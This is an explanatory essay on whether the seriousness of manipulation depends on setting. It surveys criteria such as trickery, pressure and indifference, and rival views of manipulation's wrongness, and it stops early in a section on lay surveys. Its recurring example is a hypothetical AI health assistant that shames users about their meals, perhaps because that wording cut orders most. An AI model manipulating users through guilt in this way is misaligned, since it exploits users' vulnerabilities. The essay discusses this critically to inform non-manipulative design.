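# Whether the seriousness of manipulation depends on context, and what that means for judging influence by AI systems

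## What manipulation is, and four ways setting could matter to it

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, feelings or choices that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually regard as morally suspect. Philosophers disagree about its exact definition and about when it is wrong. Part of the difficulty is that the same tactic is used in many settings. A setting is the sphere of life in which an influence occurs, such as marketing, therapy, politics, research, friendship or a game. People appear to consider a tactic more serious in some settings than in others. It is unclear whether the tactic is actually worse in those settings or only looks worse, or whether it is even the same kind of influence when the setting changes.

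In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Michael Klenk (2024) imagines a generative AI health assistant that draws on a user's recent purchases and displays the sentence "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." A friend at the table might say the same words. A charity might tell its supporters that they should be ashamed of spending on one restaurant meal what would feed a family for a week. In a role-playing game, a starving villager might say the same to a player whose character has just sat down to a feast. All four use guilt to change what someone does next, in nearly the same words. The villager's reproach seems harmless, unlike the assistant's, but explaining the difference takes some work.

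### Between persuasion and coercion

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as offering people reasons they can think about and evaluate, as a dietician does when explaining what salt does to blood pressure. Coercion means constraining people's options until the only rational choice left is the one the coercer wants, as when an insurer threatens to cancel the policy of anyone who orders takeaways. The health assistant's sentence does neither, since it gives the user no new information about the meal and leaves the user free to eat it.

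Not every influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview gives the employer little rational basis for a conclusion about the candidate, and it forces nobody, yet it would be odd to call it manipulative. Identifying manipulation therefore requires a further test, which philosophers call a criterion. Many current definitions contain one. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how experts use "manipulation" to mean influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Philosophers still disagree about whether manipulation must involve this lack of awareness or understanding.

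The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) separates two questions that people mix up in everyday talk. The identification question is which influences count as manipulation. The evaluation question is whether, when and why manipulation is wrong. The second depends partly on the first, because any explanation of why manipulation is wrong presupposes some view of what it is. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would merge the two questions, but few philosophers want to do this, because nobody could then identify a case of manipulation without first deciding whether it was wrong. Klenk also separates the questions in *(Online) Manipulation*, where an action either is or is not manipulative, but its wrongness can come in degrees.

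Both questions are still open. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies announced two journal issues for September 2026 and March 2027 on the rival accounts that the philosophers Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published as a book in 2025.

### Five criteria

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is *hidden influence*. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides, and the target is not aware of this and could not easily become aware of it. A cafeteria that puts the healthier dishes at eye level plausibly fits this definition, but a nutrition label does not, because it invites reflection. Subscriptions that are quick to start but slow and tiring to cancel, which designers call "roach motels", are harder to fit. Their victims often know exactly what the company is doing, yet Klenk still regards them as manipulated.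 Susser and colleagues reply to a similar objection, about people who openly tempt or guilt others, that the manipulator has usually tried to conceal the strategy and failed. On their view, the manipulation succeeds only while the target remains unaware. Klenk finds this hard to accept because a target who saw through the trick by luck would make the manipulation disappear, even though the manipulator had done nothing differently.

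Another long-standing idea is that manipulation *bypasses reason*, meaning that it influences people without engaging their deliberation. A clear example would be subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message too brief to notice makes the viewer go and buy a drink. (Real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much weaker.) But much innocent influence also bypasses conscious deliberation. People routinely believe a credible source without working through the evidence, and testimony is hardly a form of manipulation.

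Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from the idea that a manipulator leads the victim astray, known as the *trickery* criterion. Beliefs, desires and emotions have norms (a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the occasion), and the manipulator tries to make the target fall short of them. More recently, Noggle has said that the manipulator induces a mistake. Iago, who fills Othello with false suspicions, fits this criterion, and so does a car commercial that leads a viewer to expect youth and sex appeal from a car. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone does not obviously fit, because the parent ends up with no false belief and knows what is going on.

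Under the trickery criterion, whether making someone feel guilty is manipulation depends on whether the guilt is excessive, and by whose standard. *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft by Barnhill, describes a father who gets his daughter to cancel a holiday by repeating that her parents will be sick with fear. Barnhill explains there that this is manipulation because the father himself thinks the guilt is unwarranted. In the later published version, which Klenk quotes, the father thinks the guilt is entirely appropriate, but Barnhill still treats the case as manipulation. If that is right, manipulators need not believe that they are leading anyone astray.

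Nagging is easier to explain as *pressure*, in which the influencer attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusing, though not one serious enough to amount to coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its example from an early book on medical consent, in which a doctor lets an intimidated patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. Iago, however, manipulates Othello without attaching any such consequence to disbelieving him, so most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as sufficient for manipulation but not necessary. Noggle tries to unite pressure with trickery by arguing that pressure works when people give in against their own better judgement, and that giving in this way is itself a mistake.

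The *indifference* criterion is Klenk's own proposal. In its formal version, one person manipulates another if the first aims to get the second to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the second any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it. The function of a design can take the place of a conscious intention, so a video recommender that optimises for attention is a central case. Another is a politician who offers voters sound arguments solely because they win votes, an example that Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, borrows from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A less comfortable case is that of parents who use whatever method gets a small child's shoes on, because the child cannot yet grasp the reasons. They often satisfy both conditions too. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible, an answer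 that depends on separating the identification question from the evaluation question.

Some philosophers doubt that any single criterion can define manipulation. Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, none of them necessary. One is how far an influence departs from what we would expect in the situation. On this account, the setting is part of the concept of manipulation.

The health assistant's sentence is visible to the user, so it is not hidden influence, unless what has to stay hidden is how the software selected it. The sentence bypasses reason if shame stops the user from thinking about the meal at all. It is trickery if the shame is out of proportion to one takeaway, and pressure if feeling bad is the penalty for eating it. Under the indifference criterion, whether it is manipulation depends entirely on why the assistant displayed it. The sentence may have cut orders more than any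 other message in testing, or it may have come from a system built to draw attention to a health reason that the user really has. The wording alone doesn't show whether the sentence is manipulative. Klenk makes the same point about the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

### Impact and ethical seriousness

The impact of an influence is what it does to its target, such as changing a choice, reducing the target's control or causing harm. Its ethical seriousness is how wrong it is. The two often rise together, and harm to the target plausibly makes manipulation worse, but neither is a measure of the other. Barnhill describes a nurse who gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by flirting with him. The impact is large and entirely good, but one may still think the nurse should have found another way. A sound argument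 can change the course of someone's life without wronging that person. A guilt trip that its target laughs off has almost no impact, though it may have been shabby to attempt.

### Four claims in one phrase

The remark that the seriousness of manipulation "depends on context" is ambiguous, because setting is only one part of context, which also includes the roles, the stakes, what the parties expect, who is judging, and anything else about the situation that might matter to a judgement. Barnhill contrasts the father's guilt trip about the holiday with a second case, in which the same father tells the same daughter that she was wrong to embezzle money and should return it. She feels guilty and returns it, and Barnhill sees no manipulation. The setting is family life in both cases, but the daughter's guilt is deserved only in the second.

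Restricted to setting, the remark can express any of four claims:

1. **Identification:** the setting changes whether an influence is manipulation.
2. **Impact:** the setting changes what the influence does to its target.
3. **Seriousness:** the setting changes how wrong the manipulation is.
4. **Judgement:** the setting changes only what people think of the influence.

The clearest support for the identification claim comes from another of Barnhill's pairs. Baking cookies before a house viewing to make buyers like the house more is manipulation, but letting the smell of cookies drift out of a bakery is not, because a pleasant smell is a good reason to buy a cookie and a poor reason to buy a house. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) goes further and says that the definition itself varies by domain, so that in medicine the word may refer to undermining a patient's consent by deception and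 in politics to tricking voters.

Guilt can follow the cookie pattern. In a charity's letter, the sentence "You should be ashamed of ordering that meal while others go hungry" uses guilt to point towards a real reason to give. When a health assistant shows a user the same sentence, the guilt leads the user to skip dinner for a reason unrelated to their health. By the trickery criterion, only the second use is manipulation, though both readers may feel equally guilty and give up the same dinner. The assistant's message is not necessarily worse, and readers may well dislike both equally. The letter may be just as objectionable for another reason, such as being sent to people who asked the charity to stop writing.

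The impact claim can also hold alone. Suppose a friend and a charity each try to guilt the same person into giving twenty pounds to famine relief, and each picks guilt simply because it tends to work. The person gives the friend the money, because the two will meet again tomorrow, but throws away the charity's letter. Both attempts are manipulative by the indifference criterion, but they differ in effect. If the wrong lies in how the influencer treats the target, and the donor never misses the twenty pounds, the friend's success does not make the friend's conduct any worse. Someone who thinks the wrong lies entirely in the consequences would disagree.

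A charity collector on the street and the starving villager in the game illustrate the seriousness claim. Each says something reproachful that makes someone feel a twinge of guilt, turn round and lose a minute. Under the pressure criterion both appeals are manipulation, and their impact is the same. But the player chose a game that plays on the emotions, while the passer-by agreed to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is reasonable to think that emotional manipulation in drama, and misdirection in games and sport, are not wrong at all. It also reports the philosopher Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the parties, and that these terms vary with the relationship. The two appeals could therefore differ in seriousness even if onlookers missed the difference and were equally unconcerned by both.

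The last claim, the judgement claim, is that setting can change how people judge manipulation even when nothing else about it differs. If an assistant and a charity used the same guilt for the same purpose, with the same result and equally little excuse, people might still condemn the assistant and forgive the charity, merely because they have had such letters from charities for years and are not used to getting similar messages from an assistant on their phone.

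In real cases the claims will often be true together. A guilt appeal from a therapist may have a stronger effect than one from a stranger, and be more seriously wrong partly for that reason. A survey records only judgements, so if respondents rate the therapist's appeal as worse, their ratings are compatible with any of the four claims. Choosing between the claims takes further evidence or argument.

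### Where the question comes from

Klenk raised the question in a research agenda for designers who want generative AI that does not manipulate its users. The agenda has a conceptual part on what manipulation is and when it is bad, an empirical part on what the people affected think, and a part on design. In the empirical part, Klenk drew on the few existing surveys of how ordinary people judge manipulation and considered it important that their judgements of its impact and ethical seriousness differ by context. Klenk then asked whether empirical findings should lead researchers to revise the criteria for manipulation and, if so, how far.

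The answer matters to designers because what they have to build depends on which criterion is used. For example, a disclaimer may address hidden influence but does nothing about pressure.

However, a finding about what people judge is not enough to justify revising the criteria. One would also have to show that the judgements track a real difference between settings, and that this difference bears on whether something is manipulation and not merely on how bad it is. A person who thinks guilt trips are worse in therapy than in fundraising may still call both manipulation. The purpose of a criterion also matters. On what Klenk calls the narrow standard, a good account of manipulation captures all and only the cases of it. On the broad standard, the moral and practical consequences of adopting an account count too, so lay opinion might matter even where it is no guide to what manipulation really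 is. Klenk leaves open which standard should prevail.

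## Three views on how setting bears on the wrong of manipulation

People who agree that an influence is manipulation may still disagree about how the setting affects its wrongness. On one view, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong to some degree in every case, and a setting can supply reasons that outweigh the wrong but cannot remove it. Other philosophers treat manipulation as presumptively wrong, but think that certain settings, such as a card game, cancel the presumption, so that there is no wrong to outweigh. A third group rejects the presumption, holding that manipulation is not bad in itself and that whether it is wrong in a given case depends on the circumstances.

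### A wrong that can only be outweighed

In a case adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an FBI interrogator questions a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and intends to say nothing until it explodes. After honest argument fails, the interrogator plays on the terrorist's guilt and self-doubt and learns the bomb's location in time. Few people would say that the interrogator acted wrongly overall, but an absolutist has to, because on the absolute view manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. Kant notoriously took this position on lying, and most philosophers find it just as hard to accept for manipulation. It is even harder to accept if manipulation is defined broadly enough to include dressing up for a job interview.

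On the pro tanto view, the interrogator did something wrong, but the lives saved, and perhaps also the terrorist's evil intention, outweighed it. These reasons come from the emergency, not from interrogation as a setting. A store detective who used the same tactics to find out where a shoplifter had hidden a coat would have much weaker reasons for using them. Settings still matter, but only because weighty reasons arise more often in some, such as emergency wards, than in others, such as carpet showrooms.

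One way to test whether a wrong remains is to suppose that the interrogator could have got the location just as quickly and surely by telling the terrorist, truthfully, that her brother works next door to the bomb. This honest appeal would have been better if the emergency only outweighed the wrong of manipulation, but no better if the emergency cancelled it. The two methods have to be equally good in every other respect, or the honest appeal might look better merely because people trust the information it produces. Intuitions about the terrorist are not very firm. They are firmer if the person being questioned is a frightened witness who has done nothing wrong, and most people would probably say that the interrogator should try the honest appeal first.

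Something has to explain why the wrong is present in every case. Harm to the target can't, because some manipulation benefits its target. Showing that a government's nudges make people healthier does not settle whether the nudges are wrongfully manipulative. The more common explanation is autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, reconstruct the argument from the work of Susser and colleagues in order to attack it. Expanded to yield the pro tanto view, it runs as follows:

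1. People are autonomous when they are able to consider their choices and act on them, and when they endorse their goals and reasons on reflection.
2. Manipulation makes people act towards goals they have not chosen, or for reasons that are not really their own.
3. So manipulation undermines autonomy.
4. Undermining a person's autonomy is always pro tanto wrong.
5. So manipulation is always pro tanto wrong.

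Susser and colleagues do not need so strong a conclusion, since on Klenk and Hancock's reading they hold only that undermining autonomy is wrong in most cases. But anyone who argues that the wrong is present in every setting needs each step to hold without exception, and Klenk and Hancock doubt that manipulation always undermines autonomy. They think manipulation is related to lost autonomy as bottles are to plastic. Many bottles are plastic, but being plastic is not part of what "bottle" means, whereas being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

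Their counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough, whose designer values autonomy above all else. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped those goals, and prompts them to think again. A keen user called Cordula comes to examine and endorse whatever she does. She trains for a triathlon and stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional. She responds to reasons and approves of her own motives, so by the leading philosophical standards she is autonomous. Klenk and Hancock still think she seems manipulated, because the app has gained an overpowering influence on her life.

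Not everyone will share this impression. An app that gives people reasons and time to think about them sounds a lot like rational persuasion, and if Cordula really has surrendered to it, perhaps she is less autonomous than she appears. Klenk and Hancock also have an argument that doesn't depend on her. Whenever someone endorses an action, one can ask where the endorsement came from, then where the grounds for it came from, and so on. A theory of autonomy that required every link in this chain to be authentic would leave hardly anyone autonomous, but one that stops checking at some point can count people as autonomous even if they were manipulated further back.

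The philosopher Sarah Buss challenges the same step for different reasons, in a 2005 paper summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they do not take the choice away. She also argues that an autonomous person would not necessarily refuse to be manipulated, since courtship often involves a good deal of manipulation and may even require it. Defenders of the autonomy argument can reply that false beliefs make a person worse at achieving the goals she chose for herself, which is a kind of loss of autonomy. They can also reply that the manipulation lovers would agree to isn't the wrongful sort. But this second reply gives up the claim that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, unless what lovers do to each other is not manipulation at all.

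A harder case for the argument involves a woman who has decided, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner. One evening she is tempted to go back, and a friend stops her by exaggerating how much everyone she knows would look down on her. The friend's manipulation supports the woman's own autonomous decision, so if manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, there seems to be nothing wrong with it. Yet it still seems that the friend should have used an honest method if there was one. Some defenders of the autonomy argument could deny this. A more plausible answer is that the manipulation is pro tanto wrong because it undermines her autonomy for an evening, but right on balance because it protects her autonomy over the following years. People who think it is never acceptable to reduce someone's autonomy now to increase it later will reject the claim that the manipulation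 is right on balance.

Massimo Renzo has a different explanation, which may suit the pro tanto view better. In a 2025 paper, Renzo argues that manipulators use their targets' ability to act for reasons as a means to an end. This applies even to the friend, who wants only what the woman herself wants but still imposes that aim on her, when she should be free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Renzo can therefore explain why an honest conversation would have been better without having to show that the woman ended up less autonomous.

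In *Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) treats manipulation as presumptively wrong but accepts that a doctor may rightly manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk. Sunstein gives two grounds for the wrong. The first is Kantian and concerns people's dignity and agency. The second is that manipulators substitute their own choices for those of the people whose lives are at stake, who probably know most about them. The strength of the second ground varies with the setting. A doctor knows more than the patient about heart disease, though often less about what the patient would give up for another year of life. A company selling a credit card seldom knows anything about the customer's interests that the customer doesn't. The pro tanto view therefore needs the Kantian ground, or something like it, because on the second ground alone a sufficiently well-informed manipulator would do nothing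 wrong.

The view that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong has most difficulty with harmless settings. A poker player who bluffs uses the other players' reasoning to try to give them a false belief. If that is pro tanto wrong, something must outweigh it, and a pleasant evening does not seem enough to justify tricking one's friends. The test about alternative means also implies, strangely, that a player who could win the hand without bluffing would have a moral reason, however slight, to do so. One can reply that the wrong in a bluff is tiny, but poker players don't seem to regard bluffing as a small wrong that they put up with for the sake of the game.

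### Settings that cancel the wrong

On one view, there is a presumption against manipulation, but some settings cancel it, leaving no wrong to weigh against other reasons. If a footballer does nothing wrong by feinting to send a defender the wrong way, or an actor by making an audience weep for a fictional character, this may be why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Marcia Baron with defending a view of this kind in 2014. If nothing cancels the presumption, the manipulation is pro tanto wrong, but strong enough reasons can still outweigh that wrong, as the bomb plausibly does for the interrogator.

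This fits Baron's earlier work, in which manipulativeness is a vice of excess. Manipulative people try too hard to influence others, or do it in the wrong way, at the wrong time, to the wrong people or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is to influence too little, for example by saying nothing while a drunk guest walks to the car. If the fault is excess, influencing a defender on a football pitch calls for a different standard from influencing a grieving widow.

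Drama is probably not the best example. Sadness at a sad story may be fitting, so by the trickery criterion the actor may not be manipulating anyone. A feint in football is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because it works only if the defender believes something false. Anyone who counts the feint as manipulation but thinks it innocent needs to explain why it is innocent.

Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes the difference between outweighing and cancelling in terms of complaints. Someone who breaks a promise to save lives has a good excuse, but the other person still has a complaint and may be owed an apology. A boxer who is knocked out fairly has no complaint. Knocking people out is still "wrong by default", in Parmer's term, and Parmer thinks manipulation is too. Competitive activities exempt some manipulation because of the good things they make possible, including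 the pleasures and artistry of games.

Consent may be what cancels the wrong of manipulation in some settings, since boxers agree to fight and card players choose to play. The philosopher Sophie Gibert, whose 2023 paper Parmer is answering, objects that consent would permit too much. Gibert thinks a negotiator may play on an opponent's ego, but may not bring up sensitive information about him to make him too ashamed to bargain well. If joining a negotiation meant agreeing to have one's reasoning made worse, both tactics would be acceptable. Parmer answers that permission always has limits. Someone who lets a visitor into the house has not agreed to let the visitor break the door down, and a negotiator who gives up any complaint about being manipulated can still complain about a violation of privacy.

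That explains the case of the shameful secret, but not another of Gibert's examples, in which a chess player picks her teeth to distract her opponent. Gibert thinks nobody could penalise her for it. Parmer is less sure, and suggests the opponent might fairly call her a bad sport. Yet she has not invaded his privacy or put him in danger, so if he gave up every complaint about manipulation when he sat down, it is hard to see what he could still complain about. A better explanation is that chess players agree to only some manipulation, such as a sacrifice that conceals a trap. But we cannot tell from their consent alone which kinds they agreed to.

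Shared rules may partly explain why a tactic is acceptable in one setting and wrong in another, but they don't settle every case. Poker permits bluffing and forbids marked cards. Rugby players can be penalised for faking an injury, and American footballers for unsportsmanlike conduct. But players also criticise one another for conduct the rules allow, such as gloating or protesting every decision of the referee. Nor is a rule enough to justify a practice if one side wrote it for its own benefit. Sunstein describes a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees. If all the hotels along a beach did this and called it the rule of the trade, a family arriving for the first time would have just as much reason to complain.

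Perhaps what matters is what people can expect of each other. This would explain why a feint is acceptable even though no defender agreed to that particular one. But manipulation is often expected and still wrong. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a mother who responds to her daughter's trivial decision about her own life by asking how she can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter has seen this many times and knows exactly what her mother is doing, but it still works. If expecting manipulation made it acceptable, manipulators could excuse their behavior by repeating it.

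So the expectation has to be fair as well as mutual. In poker, everyone knows that the others may bluff, everyone may bluff in return, and anyone can leave the table and lose little more than the evening's stake. The daughter cannot leave her family so easily, and she does not want to answer one guilt trip with another. On this account, consent matters because it is good evidence that people could have stayed out, and rules matter because people learn from them what to expect. Neither is necessary, since children who make up a game of tricks as they play have no written rules and may never have agreed to anything in words.

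Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968) is the best-known attempt to extend the point beyond games. Carr was writing mainly about deception, but the argument also covers manipulation. Poker players are supposed to distrust one another and conceal their strength, and nobody thinks worse of them for it, but hiding an ace up a sleeve is still cheating. Carr argued that business also has its own ethics, separate from those of private life. In his view, executives who bluff customers, unions or officials while staying within the law are playing the game well. He thought they were not dishonest in the ordinary sense, because everyone involved understands that nobody expects the whole truth.

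Critics reply that the customers never agreed to play. Someone who buys a washing machine wants clean clothes. Few people can stop buying things altogether, and the salesperson has had thousands of similar conversations, whereas the customer may have one every ten years. Carr's defenders can point out that everybody knows salespeople exaggerate, but this shows only that customers expect it, as the daughter expects her mother's reproaches. Besides, some customers don't know it, and exaggeration works best on them, so a shared understanding can hardly be what makes the practice innocent.

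One of Gibert's cases makes the problem worse. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that sweaters and ties will seem cheap afterwards. He pays more than he would have if she had shown him the suits last. Parmer defends manipulative selling, like manipulative negotiation, by appeal to convention. That seems hasty, because two negotiators know they are in a contest, even if they do not know each other's next move, while the man buying a sweater may think the saleswoman is just showing him round the shop.

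Carr's analogy fits much better when two companies have both sent experienced negotiators, who can bluff each other and walk away. Even then it is controversial. Parmer points out that some writers on negotiation think the parties should not mislead or bluff each other at all, and should look for an agreement that serves them both. One of these writers, Jonathan Cohen, discusses doing a negotiating partner a small favour beforehand so that the partner feels indebted when the bargaining begins. If many negotiators reject such tactics, it is doubtful that they have all agreed to the same game. Parmer interprets disputes like this as disputes about which conventions people should have, which would mean that the existence of a convention cannot settle whether people should have it.

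A courtroom is harder to classify. A lawyer may choose a charismatic expert witness, a family man, partly because the jury will like him. The jurors did not volunteer and cannot manipulate the lawyer in return, so the conditions that cancel the wrong in poker are missing. Parmer reports, without endorsing, a different defence of adversarial tactics. If lawyers had to disclose everything damaging that they found, they might investigate less, and the court would end up with less evidence. A practice that looks unfair to the people involved might therefore serve a purpose they share, which for jurors is reaching the right verdict. This would justify letting each side withhold its own evidence, but it would not obviously justify choosing a witness for his charm, which is not evidence about the facts.

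Gibert would say that no cancelling condition is needed, because manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right of the target, such as a right against being misled. Parmer has two main replies. First, people constantly complain of having been manipulated, and if manipulation as such were no ground for complaint, Gibert would have to explain why so many of them make the same mistake. Second, Gibert's theory requires the target to have a suitable right in every case where manipulation is wrong. In one of Gibert's cases, Molly wants to date Tom, so she tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom, who is not tall, concludes that Sue is not interested. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people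 while permitting manipulation.

### Manipulation that is not bad at its core

Cohen (2025), in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, rejects the presumption for a different reason. The first chapter, *An Elusive Concept*, follows an ordinary parent through the first hour of the day. The parent keeps the alarm clock ten minutes fast to create a false sense of urgency. When a small daughter will not get dressed, the parent tells her that she must be truly grown up if she can do it faster than the parent can. This makes the parent late for a meeting, so the parent texts a sensitive colleague and makes the delay sound a little more dramatic than it was. On the stairs, the parent gives a grumpy landlord a big smile. Cohen counts all of these as manipulation. Some of them are open to criticism, most obviously the text message, but it would be odd to think that the parent has spent the morning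 doing wrong.

Cohen's account of manipulation as a cluster of features is meant to cover cases as different as these. Its ten criteria include intending to influence someone and getting into that person's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, and a lack of transparency. It also matters whether the influencer acts for their own sake and whether the target is a pawn in a larger plan. The more criteria an influence meets, the closer it comes to a typical case of manipulation, and there is no sharp point at which manipulation begins.

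A metaphor unites the cluster. Cohen thinks that to see something as manipulation is to see it as "mechanification", or treating a person as a machine that one can operate. People already use this metaphor when they say that someone is pushing their buttons. The parent who tells the child that quick dressers are grown up is pushing a button in this sense.

Setting affects another of the ten criteria, how far an influence departs from what people would expect in the situation. Everyone expects candidates to wear smart clothes to a job interview, and Cohen observes that we would normally just call this dressing appropriately. To add another example, a white coat is expected on a doctor in a hospital but would be fairly obviously manipulative on somebody selling vitamins door to door. For Cohen, the setting helps make the interview suit less manipulative, so it does not have to excuse the suit.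 This does not settle how wrong an influence is, since a surprise party departs far from what its target expects and is usually a kindness.

In a forthcoming article, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues first that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong. If it were, some feature that makes acts wrong would have to be present in every case. Deception is absent from an open guilt trip, and Cohen argues that exploitation and disrespect for autonomy are each absent from some cases too. How convincing this is depends on whether the list of features is complete. A follower of Renzo will object that it omits the manipulator's use of the target's agency as a means, which is present in every case. The argument is also closely tied to the cluster account, on which no feature is necessary for manipulation. If that account is right, it follows that no wrong-making feature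 is necessary either. Philosophers who think that manipulation has a definition can reject both claims.

Cohen discusses disrespect further in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, another chapter of the book. Cohen denies that treating someone as a machine involves the same disrespect as treating them as an object, though the two sound similar. People at play don't disrespect each other just because they aren't always reasoning with each other. Politeness often depends on manipulation, as does protecting someone's privacy. When a guest is about to be asked about a recent divorce, a host might steer the conversation towards the food. The host manages everyone at the table without giving them a reason, but treats the guest with more respect than an honest explanation would.

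The other main argument is that manipulation is not even bad in itself, because a good human life depends on it. Cohen calls it a "social lubricant" that puts insecure people at ease, smooths over misunderstandings and helps people cooperate where reasoned argument would fail or make things worse. In *On Manipulation in Politics*, Cohen extends this to public life and argues that some political manipulation is neither bad nor wrong and would exist even in a realistic utopia.

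Something can be indispensable and still be bad. States may be unable to do without prisons, but locking people up is bad. Cohen's point is stronger because the honest alternative is often worse in itself. Suppose a host flatters a shy guest a little so that she will join the conversation. The host could have taken her aside and explained that statistically she had no reason to be nervous. By the test used on the interrogator, if the flattery were a pro tanto wrong, we should wish that the honest method had been available and equally effective. But the honest method seems tactless, and we don't much wish for it.

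Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, agrees that using the word so broadly is coherent. Evolutionary psychologists sometimes use "manipulation" to mean influencing other people. But he replies that in ordinary conversation, calling an influence manipulation is partly a way of criticising it. The host would be hurt to be called manipulative. Cohen's explanation is that manipulation seems bad because its most extreme examples are bad, and people think of Iago rather than the smile for the landlord.

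Some of this disagreement is about what "manipulation" means. If the word covers the flattering host, it is very hard to maintain that all manipulation is wrong, and if it doesn't, Cohen's best examples no longer count. Noggle points out that a neutral definition still leaves the moral question open, since one has to explain why the wrongful instances are wrong. But the two sides would disagree even if they agreed on a definition. Both would call the mother's guilt trip manipulation, for example. On a presumptive view, one can object to it just because it is manipulation, and the mother has to find an excuse. On Cohen's view, the objection has to be that she was exploiting her daughter's affection or interfering in something that was none of her business.

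Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons, which he defended in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), is a general theory that could support a view like Cohen's. It holds that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing in another, or may count against it. If a wall looks red to someone, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if the person knows that a drug has made blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the wall is blue. Dancy thinks the same is true of moral reasons. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but perhaps not if it turns out that they stole it from a library.

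For manipulation, this would mean that being manipulative can make an act worse in a consulting room, make no difference in a shop, and make it better somewhere else. Cohen gives a possible example of the last case, although in an argument about coercion. A woman who wants her husband to stay at home seduces him, knowing that he finds this hard to resist. He sees what she is doing, enjoys it, and starts to pretend that he needs to go out. She sees through the pretence and decides to continue the game. Something would be lost if they explained their intentions and agreed on how to spend the evening, so the manipulation is plausibly part of what is good about the exchange.

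A critic can say that the playfulness is the good thing here and the manipulation is only the means to it. Similarly, one might say of Dancy's borrowed book that the real reason was always to return things to their rightful owners, and that this reason has not changed. This common objection to holism cannot be settled quickly, because any apparent change in a reason can be redescribed as a more complicated reason that stays the same. Holism is also a claim about reasons in general. Dancy allows that particular reasons might happen to count in the same direction every time, so a holist can still believe that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong.

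Holism also does not favour Cohen over Baron. Dancy accepts that some features are default reasons, which count unless something switches them off. If manipulation is a default reason against an act, a shared game could switch it off, which is almost exactly the view that some settings cancel the wrong. Holism leads to Cohen's position only if we add that manipulation by default counts neither for nor against an act, and the evidence for this has to come from examples like the host and the landlord.

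### Whether anything is left to regret

The disagreement is clearest in cases where everyone accepts that the manipulation was justified. Gibert discusses a police negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. Because nobody owes the hostage taker an apology afterwards, Gibert concludes that the negotiator did not wrong him even slightly. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is normally a serious wrong. By taking hostages, he gave up his right not to be treated in these ways. So the fact that no apology is owed is compatible with manipulation being wrong by default. It does count against the pro tanto view, on which the negotiator wronged him for a good reason, although one could hold that an act can be regrettable without calling for an apology.

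The woman who nearly returned to her abusive partner is a better test, because she has given up no right. Suppose that a year later she is safe and well, and learns that her friend exaggerated what people would think of her. On the pro tanto view, the friend did the right thing but still owes her at least an explanation. Someone who shares Baron's view should agree. The friends were not playing a game, and their friendship gave her no reason to expect the exaggeration, so the wrong was outweighed rather than cancelled. If the friend had instead won a large pot from her at cards by bluffing, the friend would owe her no explanation.

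Cohen asks whether our dependence on manipulation is tragic, and answers that manipulation is not inherently bad. On this view, the friend could still regret misleading her, or making her feel despised when she was already miserable. But if the friend had kept her at home that night with charm and a well-timed bottle of wine, Cohen could say there was nothing to regret. Someone who holds the pro tanto view and counts the charm as manipulation would still think the friend should have looked for another way, and should do so next time.

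## Surveys of where people think they are manipulated and how free they feel

Klenk's claim that people's judgements differ by context rests on surveys, whereas philosophers who disagree about harmless manipulation often appeal to what people would ordinarily think of a bluff or a bit of flattery. The surveys are reported in four papers, one by the psychologist Magda Osman and three by Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis. Klenk describes them as the only studies that deal explicitly with how ordinary people conceive of manipulation. (Klenk dates the joint papers to 2021, 2022 and 2023, but the journal's print issues are from 2024 and 2025.) The papers are much more informative about where people suspect hidden influence and how free they feel under it than about whether they think it is wrong.

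### Examples from everyday life

The first experiment in Osman's *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice* (2020) used an open question, with 399 participants, about a hundred each from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The instructions explained that an unconscious process influences what people do without their being aware of how. Participants then described a typical situation in which they thought someone had used psychological research on the unconscious to manipulate behaviour.

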